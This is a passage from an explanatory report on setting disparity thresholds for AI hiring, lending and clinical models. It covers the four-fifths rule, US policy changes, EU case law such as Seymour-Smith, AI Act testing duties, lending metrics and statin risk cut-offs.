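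In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The vote left the Uniform Guidelines in place, but Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported the same month that the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

### Whether the rule is still on the books

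By early December there was no report that the EEOC had issued the rescission. Its published agenda, covered in National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. These dates are estimates with no legal force. Until a final rule takes effect, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's regulations at 29 CFR 1607.4(D).

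The EEOC placed the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines at the final stage of rulemaking without inviting public comment. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, covers the recordkeeping requirements, under which employers keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnic group. The EEOC could therefore withdraw the four-fifths rule but still require employers to keep the records needed to calculate the ratio.

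Other agencies also adopted the Uniform Guidelines, and according to the EEOC's agenda entry, the EEOC's rescission would not affect how those agencies interpret them. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* shows that the Labor Department's copy, at 41 CFR part 60-3, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 16 June 2026. That copy rests partly on Executive Order 11246, which covered federal contractors and which the government has since revoked.

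A dated citation should therefore also include the agency's name. For example, "Below the EEOC's four-fifths screening guideline, 29 CFR 1607.4(D), in force on the date of this audit" is accurate while the regulation remains in effect. If the regulation is rescinded, the accurate wording is "the former EEOC guideline", and the organisation has to give its own reason for still using it.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove both their numeric threshold and their method for validating hiring procedures. Courts have long accepted that method as a way to prove business necessity, but *National Law Review* considers it an open question whether they would continue to do so after a rescission. The method draws on decades of research and on Supreme Court precedent that do not depend on the Guidelines, so an employer would be rash to discard its validation studies.

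### The argument of the June opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer is exposed to a disparate impact claim. It reasons that the easiest protection is to equalize results across groups, which means making decisions because of race or sex. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that it also forbids the government to push private employers into doing so.

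In the Office's view, the Uniform Guidelines add to this pressure. They require validation only where a procedure has an adverse impact, but an employer must compare results by group to find out whether it does. Validation is also burdensome. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study showing that test scores predict job performance, 25 for one showing that a test measures a relevant trait, and 19 for one showing that a test's content represents the job.

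Its solution is to treat disparate impact as a way of detecting intentional discrimination that would otherwise be hard to prove. Suppose a practice harms one group, serves no plausible business purpose and has a harmless substitute that the employer refuses to adopt. A hidden motive is then a reasonable guess. The Office would impose liability only in cases of roughly that kind, and it changes each step of the claim to match:

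- **Causation.** The claimant has to identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity, from the first pleading onwards.
- **Business necessity.** A practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores (from a US university entrance exam) are presumptively job-related.
- **Alternatives.** The claimant has to prove that a substitute would work equally well, counting its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

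Under this reading, the ratio of 0.767 would pose little legal risk to the hypothetical employer. The employer could point out that the tool scores relevant experience, and the applicant would then have to find an equally cheap and effective tool that selects more women.

The Office never discusses the four-fifths figure. Its objection would apply equally to a limit of 0.7 or 0.9, so an organisation cannot answer the objection by choosing a different ratio. It can instead show that it uses the ratio to find practices worth examining, and then judges each practice by whether it suits the job.

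The Office still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence for intentional discrimination, including in claims that an employer has a pattern of it. It also insists that disparate impact law protects men and white applicants as much as anyone else, so it is not enough for an employer to check only the women's ratio. The opinion does not address age discrimination because that falls under a different statute.

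### The former officials' reply

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They object that the Office ignores the text of Title VII, which since 1964 has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, in words that do not mention motive. They also point out that the Office relies on a concurring opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that no other justice joined, and overlooks how the majority reconciled disparate impact with disparate treatment.

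Burrows (2026) responds to the point about incentives in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer whose requirements fit the job does not need to balance its hiring numbers. Burrows gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not connect to the work, although many of them had already done similar work successfully. The EEOC obtained relief for them in 2021.

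Burrows worries most about AI. A screening model can reject people for reasons the employer cannot explain, and the duty to show that a practice is job-related is one of the few legal reasons to check whether the model works. If hiring procedures are presumed to be job-related, an employer could buy an untested tool and wait for someone else to prove that it is useless.

The reply is stronger on the statutory text. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Office's presumption that common practices already meet this test removes much of that burden, and it depends on reading "necessity" as something close to "usefulness". The Office also inserts "equally effective", in brackets, into its quotation of the third step. Case law gives some support for that standard, but the words are not in the provision.

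Among recent decisions, the Office relies most on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to situations that suggest intentional discrimination. The Office extends that decision to employment, which the Court did not do. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned deliberately drawing an electoral district by race, whereas the employment provisions are neutral between races. A court could still accept the Office's comparison, and an employer that plans to keep a tool for years should allow for that.

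Neither side has much evidence about incentives. In *Ricci*, the Office's main example, the employer acted on race and lost, so existing law already punished the behaviour the Office fears. The former officials say the Office identifies no evidence of pressure on employers. But developers rebuild hiring models until the ratio reaches 0.8, as Raghavan and Kim described, so a published number does influence them. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends on how they change the model.

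### Who has to follow the opinion

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the opinion as binding only the EEOC, which requested it. OPM chose to follow it anyway. Courts may find it persuasive or ignore it. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal an act of Congress.

| Who | What the federal withdrawal changes | What still applies |
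|---|---|---|
| EEOC | It has to follow the opinion and is unlikely to bring disparate impact cases | Title VII, including its disparate impact provision |
| Federal agencies as employers | OPM's rules no longer refer to the Uniform Guidelines | OPM's requirement that procedures be job-related |
| Federal courts | Nothing binding | The statute and Supreme Court precedent |
| Rejected applicants | They can expect little help from the EEOC | Their own right to sue |
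| State agencies | Nothing directly | State discrimination law |

For a private employer, the main change is that a federal investigation over a ratio of 0.767 has become improbable. Applicants could still sue, as the continuing case against the software company Workday shows. The former officials warn that employers who rely on the opinion to adopt untested procedures may face private and state claims. A later administration could also reverse the policy.

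Lawyers commonly advise employers to keep testing, but under attorney-client privilege so that opponents cannot easily obtain the results. But an employer that relies on its analysis in court to justify a threshold will probably have to disclose it, so it needs to decide early which parts of its reasoning it is prepared to show.

### Changing results to reach the ratio

Because of *Ricci*, an employer should not simply correct a low ratio. New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose firefighters for promotion. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic candidates, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued.

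The Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment when it discarded the exam results because of the candidates' race. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven did not. Minority candidates passed at about half the white rate, far below four-fifths, and the Court accepted that this was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. But a low ratio alone fell well short of a strong basis in evidence. The exams were job-related, and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused to use an equally valid alternative.

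Suppose the hypothetical employer sees its ratio of 0.767 and, before sending the invitations, replaces the five lowest-scoring men on the list with the five highest-scoring women who missed it. It now invites 295 men and 143 women, which raises the ratio to 0.81. But five men have lost interviews because of their sex, and the employer has recorded that motive. *Ricci* was about race, but a federal appeals court applied its reasoning to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011).

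A separate part of Title VII, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out a standard technical repair for a hiring model, which is to lower the decision cut-off for the group with the lower selection rate. Software can offer this option without warning that a US employer may break the law by using it.

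### Looking for a better model before use

The majority in *Ricci* allowed an employer to consider, before it uses a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. At that stage, no candidate has earned a result that the employer could take away.

For an AI tool, this usually means searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer builds several versions, runs them on the same test data, and compares their accuracy and impact ratios. Suppose the hypothetical employer discovers that its tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women in its data. It removes that input and finds that the tool predicts job performance as well as before. The new version would have selected 290 (29%) of the men and 148 (24.7%) of the women among the earlier applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The employer then uses this version, with the same cut-off for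 everyone, on the next round of applicants.

| | Swapping candidates after scoring | Replacing the model before use |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Who is on a finished list | How the tool scores everyone |
| Role of sex in each decision | Decides who gains or loses a place | None |
| Impact ratio | 0.81 | 0.85 on test data |
| Evidence of job-relatedness | None added | Equal accuracy without the employment-gap input |
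| Main legal risk | Disparate treatment under *Ricci* | A claim that the employer chose the model for its effect on group balance |

The risk in the last cell arises because the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Read as broadly as possible, that view would cover a developer who chooses a model because it has the higher ratio. But under the third step of a Title VII claim, an employer can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and it cannot adopt one without comparing effects on groups. The Office keeps that step in its own version of the test, so it can hardly object to every such comparison.

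An employer can reduce the risk by having a job-related reason for its choice of model. A good explanation would be "We removed employment gaps because they did not predict performance, and we found this while investigating a low ratio." The employer can also use it to answer an applicant who asks in the third step why the employer did not look for something better. "We tried 40 models and kept the one that reached 0.8" is a poor explanation, particularly if the chosen model is less accurate.

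### State rules

California, New Jersey, Illinois and Colorado have made rules that apply to AI in hiring, and none of those rules gives an employer immunity for achieving a ratio of 0.8.

California law comes closest to specifying the figure. The state's employment regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference, so they include the four-fifths rule, which originated in California, and a federal rescission does not by itself remove it. Amendments in force since 1 October 2025 apply the regulations to automated decision systems. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence, along with the test's quality, scope, recency and results, and the employer's response. Testing can therefore help an employer, but it does not settle the case. An employer that measured a ratio of 0.767 and did nothing could be worse off for having the report.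 Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that expressly cover automated hiring tools. The rules follow a sequence similar to Title VII's, in which the employer justifies the practice and the parties argue over less discriminatory alternatives. A bias test can provide evidence on those questions.

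An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring or promotion, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. It sets no ratio and creates no defence for employers who test their AI. Neither the amendment nor New Jersey's rules require an impact assessment.

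Colorado's 2024 AI Act went furthest as written. It required organisations that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to complete impact assessments. Those that met its requirements would be presumed to have taken that care, a stronger legal benefit for following a process than California offers. The act did not set a ratio. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and debate continued over replacing it with a narrower law, so an employer should check which version applies before it relies on those assessments to justify a threshold.

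New York City, whose audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios, sets no passing mark either.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

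Title VII preserves state discrimination laws, except where they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right that liability for unequal results pushes employers to discriminate, the federal government could argue that state disparate impact rules fall within that exception. An employer that responds to a low ratio by improving its tool rather than changing finished lists is in a better position whichever side wins.

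## Finding a threshold where the law gives no number

The European Union and the United Kingdom have no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Both forbid indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, but neither specifies how large the disadvantage must be. EU law and section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 allow much the same defence, that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

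Once a claimant shows the disadvantage, the burden of proof moves to the employer. The employer can show either that the gap has nothing to do with the protected characteristic or that the employer has a good enough reason for the rule. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the European Court of Justice required the rule to meet a real business need and to be suitable and necessary to meet it.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that legislators and judges left the number out on purpose. How much disparity is too much depends on the kind of harm, whether the group is a minority, and the country's history. The European Court of Justice has used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" instead of percentages. It doesn't always require statistics. In one German case, it observed that a preference for job applicants who had done military service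 disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve. One of the Court's advisers warned that requiring statistics could start a "battle of numbers", which would favour whichever side could produce the more convincing figures.

### Seymour-Smith

The best-known attempt to have the Court set a number began in Britain in 1991, when Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs after about 15 months. British law let employees claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years with the same employer. The women argued that this condition indirectly discriminated against women, because fewer women than men could meet it. In 1985, when the government introduced the condition, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89.

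The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked the European Court of Justice how large a gap had to be to count. The judgment, *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), records three proposals. The claimants wanted anything more than a minimal difference to count, provided the statistics were significant, covered the whole workforce and showed a long-term pattern. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance.

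The Court adopted none of them. It told national courts to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition. The 1985 figures did not appear to show this "on the face of it". A smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. The national court had to decide what to conclude from the figures.

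The case then returned to Britain, where the relevant year was 1991, the year of the dismissals. The House of Lords' *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000) sets out the figures for each year from 1985 to 1993, four of which appear here with the ratios added:

| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 points | 0.89 |
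| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 points | 0.89 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 points | 0.90 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 points | 0.95 |

Five judges split three to two on these numbers. Lord Slynn, with whom Lord Steyn agreed, saw no considerable disparity. He thought it would be odd to find no discrimination in 1985 but to find it in 1991, when the ratio had slightly improved. Lord Nicholls placed the figures in "borderline country" but concluded that a gap of this size, lasting seven years across the whole national workforce, was considerable. Lord Goff and Lord Jauncey agreed with him, so his view had the majority.

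The women still lost. Slynn and Steyn had found no discrimination that needed justifying, and the other three judges accepted the government's justification that a longer qualifying period would make employers more willing to hire. The evidence for this was thin, consisting mainly of reports in which small percentages of employers said that employment protection law might discourage them from recruiting. Nicholls thought it sufficient because governments have broad discretion in social policy. A private employer cannot count on the same discretion, since the *Bilka* test requires its rule to be necessary.

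Nicholls also held that a measure that was lawful at first can later become unlawful. A government has to check periodically whether the measure is working, and the larger the disparity, the more diligent it has to be. An organisation that relies on a justification for its own gap would be wise to do the same.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court gave a provisional view of a single year's figures, and a majority of the British judges later decided that a similar gap, sustained for years, did need justifying. Wachter and colleagues overstate the European judgment when they describe it as a ruling that the two-year condition was not indirect discrimination. The case does not make a ratio of 0.89 safe.

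It also doesn't settle the hypothetical employer's position, and a judge could reasonably lean either way. The employer's gap of 7 points is smaller than the British gap of 8.5 points in 1985, but its ratio of 0.767 is much lower than the British ratio of 0.89. The employer's data also cover only one round of 1,600 applicants, while the British figures covered millions of workers over several years.

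### Counting who loses

In other cases the European Court has instead used women's share of the people a rule disadvantages. It found 80% sufficient in one case, and 87% and 87.9% sufficient in two cases about part-time workers. An adviser to the Court thought 60% would probably be too low. Wachter and colleagues call the underlying test negative dominance, because the protected group has to make up more than half of the people disadvantaged.

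These percentages make poor disparity limits because they depend on the size of the group. The hypothetical employer rejected 1,162 people, of whom 462, or 39.8%, were women. Women were therefore well under half of those rejected, even though their selection rate was only 76.7% of men's. The problem is worse for small minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that makes a decision harming all 10 of the Black employees. If the decision also harms just 10 of the white employees, Black employees no longer make up more than half of those harmed, so the percentage no longer shows the disparity.

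### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a measure that compares the people who lose out with the people who benefit, and allows for legitimate differences between them. They call it conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share some attribute R, such as the job they applied for, it uses two proportions:

A = protected people selected / all people selected

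D = protected people rejected / all people rejected

There is a disparity if the protected group's share of the people rejected (D) is greater than its share of the people selected (A). With no condition applied, women are 39.8% of the people the hypothetical employer rejected and 31.5% of those it selected, so there is a disparity.

Now suppose that the applicants had been competing for two kinds of post:

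| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of selected (A) | Women's share of rejected (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering posts | 200 of 500 | 36 of 90 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Support posts | 100 of 500 | 102 of 510 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 | 138 of 600 | 31.5% | 39.8% |

Within each kind of post, men and women succeed at the same rate, 40% for engineering and 20% for support. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the posts with more competition.

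Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, according to data statisticians published in 1975. In the six departments that Wachter and colleagues re-examine, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. The gap slightly reverses when the departments' figures are averaged, weighted by number of applicants, with women making up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

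The result depends on the choice of R. Conditioning on the type of post is reasonable if applicants chose freely, but it would hide discrimination if the employer had steered women towards support work. Conditioning on gaps in employment would remove the effect of the factor that a rejected woman might want to challenge. Testing every possible R doesn't solve this, because some combinations will show a disparity by chance.

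Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts to decide which conditions are reasonable and how much disparity is too much. The measure shows only the size of a gap. They prefer it to a significance test, which flags trivial gaps when there are enough data. They compare the problem to medicine, where a treatment can have a real effect that makes no useful difference to patients.

### The case for a legal margin

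A developer therefore has to decide now whether to release a system, even though a court may not rule for years on whether the gap was acceptable.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues argue that the law should set a margin. The law would presume that a developer who stayed inside it had complied, leaving a claimant to prove discrimination, but would presume discrimination if the developer went outside it. Developers would know what regulators expect, and people harmed by a system could more easily bring a case if its operator had ignored the margin. They thought the AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote in 2023, was a suitable place for it.

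Their own experiments show how hard it would be to set the margin. They trained models on data about reoffending, income and law school admissions, and required the ratio of favourable predictions between groups to reach a chosen minimum. They had no legal or subject experts to consult, so they picked the minimums arbitrarily, with values from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the dataset and the group. In the reoffending data, tightening the requirement raised the ratio between men and women from 0.79 to 0.82. But it lowered a second ratio, based on conditional demographic disparity among people with similar criminal records, from 0.83 to 0.58, where 1 means equality. A developer could therefore have met a legal margin on one measure by making the other much worse.

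A single margin for every system therefore looks like a bad idea. Margins for particular uses, each tied to a stated measure, are easier to defend. Wachter and colleagues object to developers setting the line between legal and illegal disparity by default, because developers have no democratic mandate to do so. But where the law gives no number, developers still have to draw some line whenever they decide to release a system. The objection applies more strongly to treating a developer's number as proof of legality than to having a number at all. An organisation can use its own limit to decide when to investigate, redesign or stop, and still accept that a court will decide for itself whether a disparity is legal.

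### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act as adopted contains no such margin. Providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, must choose their own thresholds before testing. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose.

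The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". A sensible reading is a limit that includes a degree of confidence, such as "we are 95% confident that the gap in true positive rates is below five points". Article 9 doesn't say that every threshold has to concern a gap between groups. A provider could set thresholds only for overall accuracy, but it would struggle to show that it had met its other duties.

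One of those duties, in Article 10, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article sets no acceptable level of bias.

Checking for bias by ethnicity or health requires data that EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the article, also extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Data on sex is not in this sensitive category, so an employer comparing men with women does not need the exception.

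Annex IV lists what the provider has to put in its technical documentation. The list includes:

- the metrics it used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed test reports;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used;
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system;
- the trade-offs it made in the design.

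Under the third heading, the provider of a hiring tool could explain why it limits gaps between groups in selection rates rather than in error rates, and what the largest gap it allows would mean for applicants.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Discrimination law applies in the meantime.

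Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the AI Act standards as still to come, so at that point no European bias figure could give a provider this presumption. Even a published figure would only help to show compliance with the AI Act, and a rejected applicant could still claim indirect discrimination.

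### Measures and rules in US lending

American lenders have worked with disparity measures for years, again without a number in the statute. For approvals they use the adverse impact ratio:

AIR = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

This is the same as the impact ratio, except that lenders usually choose the comparison group in advance, such as white or male applicants, instead of using whichever group has the highest rate. If a lender approves 51% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.85.

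A ratio of approval rates cannot describe a gap in credit scores or interest rates, where each person receives a value rather than a yes or no. For these, lenders use the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean of the protected group − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation across all applicants

Suppose women pay an average interest rate of 13.2% and men 12%, and the standard deviation is 4 points. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation puts scores and prices on a common scale, but the same difference in price can then produce different SMDs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the SMD would be 0.6, although women would still pay 1.2 points more. A lender should therefore also state the difference in money, which here is roughly $120 in the first year of a $10,000 loan.

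The psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled an SMD of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He offered these widely known labels as rough conventions for behavioural research, for use when nothing better was available. They give no basis for deciding how much extra interest a borrower should have to pay.

Public reviews of Upstart, a company whose AI models assess applicants for personal loans, show how lenders can use these measures. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax published the reviews between 2021 and 2024, under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. The firm considered both practical and statistical significance. After finding a gap in approvals for Black applicants, it looked for less discriminatory models. That search raised the question of how much predictive accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap.

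The legal reason for such work has weakened. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but, unlike Title VII, does not explicitly mention disparate impact. Lenders took the concept largely from Regulation B, which implements the act, and from the regulation's official commentary. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed amending it to state that the act does not support disparate impact claims. By August 2026, American Banker listed the bureau among the agencies that would not enforce disparate impact.

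Mortgage lenders are in a different position because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the act allows disparate impact claims, and a change to Regulation B cannot undo that. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to measure its gaps. But because the Court also warned against remedies that impose racial quotas, the lender should present a limit on those gaps as a trigger for examining its model rather than as a target for approvals by race.

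### Borrowing a number from another field

An organisation with no threshold of its own can argue by analogy from one used elsewhere. The stakes should be similar, so that people disadvantaged by the gap lose something of comparable importance in both cases. The measure should be the same, since a limit on selection rates has no obvious meaning for error rates. The threshold should also serve the same purpose, whether that is to prompt an investigation, describe a research result or forbid a system's use.

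Here is how three numbers fare if the hypothetical employer wants to borrow one as the largest gap it will accept in its screening tool:

| Number | Stakes | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, from the four-fifths rule | Match: access to a job | Match: selection rates | No match: it prompts an investigation |
| 0.89, from *Seymour-Smith* | Partial match: access to a legal claim after losing a job | Close match: share of each sex that meets a condition | No match: judges assessed one disputed rule and disagreed |
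| 0.2, from Cohen | No match: no particular harm in view | No match: averages, not selection rates | No match: it describes research results |

A partial match can still be useful if the organisation adjusts the number and explains how. For example, a lender that normally approves 60% of men wants a limit that prompts an investigation. Approval rates resemble selection rates in hiring, so it starts from the 0.8 ratio used there. If the best-placed group in hiring has a selection rate of 30%, that ratio permits a gap of 6 percentage points. At the lender's approval rate it permits 12 points, which would mean 1,200 more refusals among 10,000 women than if they were approved at the men's rate. If the lender thinks refusing a loan is about as serious as refusing an interview, it can keep the gap at 6 points by raising the limit to 0.9. Approval rates of 51% for women and 60% for men would then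 fail, though they would pass at 0.8.

An opponent could challenge that argument on two points. The lender assumes that a loan matters about as much as an interview, which its applicants may dispute. It also relies on the original figure, which may have been a compromise between 70% and 90%. The lender can defend 0.9 as a consistent extension of an established screen, but it needs separate evidence about the harm to borrowers to call a 6-point gap acceptable.

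## Using health guidelines and device standards

An organisation can borrow two kinds of number from health care. Treatment guidelines supply decision cut-offs, such as the level of heart risk at which doctors should offer a drug. Device standards supply tolerances for measurement error, and a standard that limits the difference in error between groups sets a disparity limit. Decision cut-offs and disparity limits are easy to confuse. A hospital that follows a national guideline has a good reason to treat patients above a certain risk, but the guideline doesn't limit how much worse the hospital's AI system may perform for Black patients than for white ones.

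### How a committee arrived at 7.5%

Statins lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. For people who have had neither, US guidelines base the decision to prescribe a statin on the predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The 2019 guidance from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advised doctors to consider a statin when that risk was above 7.5%, and a high dose when it was above 20%. Between 5% and 7.5%, treatment was an option in some circumstances.

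Foryciarz (2021), in *The Meaning of Thresholds*, traces the 7.5% threshold to the committee behind the 2013 guideline. The committee considered 5% and 7.5%, which matched the ten-year rates of heart attack and stroke in the control groups of four trials. It then compared the number of patients treated for each heart attack or stroke prevented with the number treated for each extra case of diabetes, a known side effect. At 7.5%, treatment would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than it would cause cases of diabetes, at both moderate and high doses.

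Of 1,000 untreated people with a risk of 7.5%, 75 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Pfohl and colleagues estimate that a moderate dose cuts the risk by 27.5%, which would spare about 21 people, or one for every 48 treated. At a risk of 5%, doctors would have to treat about 73 people to spare one.

The committee also made a value judgement when it treated a heart attack or stroke as worse than a new case of diabetes, but it never stated how much worse. According to Foryciarz, if the two counted equally, the benefits would match the harms at a risk of about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high doses. Giving heart attacks and strokes more weight would lower both figures. The committee therefore set its cut-off higher than its own comparison of benefits and harms required, and Foryciarz describes the result as expert consensus rather than the output of an optimisation.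 The 20% cut-off came later, in 2018, to stress that high-risk patients gain most from intensive treatment.

A hospital can accurately write that trials supported treatment at 7.5% and that an expert committee thought it a sensible place to start, but not that the trials determined the number.

### The weighting inside a cut-off

Net benefit is a measure that makes this kind of value judgement explicit. For a cut-off t and a population of N patients, the standard formula is:

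Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are again the counts of true and false positives, and the outcome is a heart attack or stroke. The final fraction is the weight of one unnecessary treatment relative to one missed patient. It is 0.075 / 0.925, or about one twelfth, at a threshold of 7.5%, and one quarter at 20%.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack or stroke. A model with a 7.5% cut-off flags 80 of them, along with 300 of the other 900. Its net benefit is 80 / 1,000 − 300 / 1,000 × 0.081, or 0.056. A model that finds 56 such patients per 1,000 and leads to no unnecessary treatment would have the same net benefit. Treating all 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of only 0.027.

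This formula assigns the same loss to every missed patient, although a statin would have helped only some of them. Pfohl and colleagues therefore also derive a version based on how much treatment reduces risk. At their figure of a 27.5% relative reduction, a statin lowers a 7.5% risk by about 2.1 percentage points. A cut-off of 7.5% then suits a patient who thinks ten years on the drug, including side effects, would be about 1/48 as bad as a heart attack or stroke. Someone who minds taking daily pills more than that should start at a higher risk.

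The 2013 committee used neither formula. But a hospital that builds the cut-off into software applies the same weighting to every patient, so it should be ready to defend that weighting.

### What changed in 2026

The 7.5% cut-off is now out of date. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) retired the 2018 cholesterol guideline and adopted a new set of risk equations called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give the new cut-offs, which appear here beside the old ones:

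| Ten-year risk category | Older equations (2018–19 guidance) | PREVENT (2026 guideline) |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline: a statin is an option after discussion | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Intermediate: usually at least a moderate dose | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| High: high dose | 20% and above | 10% and above |

The new guideline also allows treatment at a low ten-year risk for some people aged 30 to 59, if their cholesterol is fairly high or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

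The lower cut-offs are less generous than they look, because the risk scale changed too. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) reports that PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations. A patient who used to score 7.5% would therefore typically score between 3.75% and 4.5%, which is below the new 5% cut-off.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using national survey data on 24,199 adults. Switching to PREVENT and keeping the 7.5% cut-off would have removed about 10.4 million people from the group who take statins or should be offered them. Lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back about 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. Under the guideline's weaker recommendations, which include the 3% cut-off and the 30-year rule, the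 group instead grew by 20.8 million. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a smaller study that estimated the growth in eligibility at nearly 25 million.

The published rationale for the new cut-offs has two parts. First, in trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms once the ten-year event rate reached 3%. Second, a PREVENT cut-off of 3% makes about as many adults candidates for a statin as a 5% cut-off did with the older equations. Keeping the number of candidates stable may be sensible for a health system, but it isn't evidence that the cut-off is right for any patient.

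A hospital that cites a guideline cut-off therefore has to name the edition and the equations that go with it. If it uses its own AI model instead of PREVENT, it also has to check that patients given a 5% score have an actual risk of about 5%.

### When 7.5% means something else for one group

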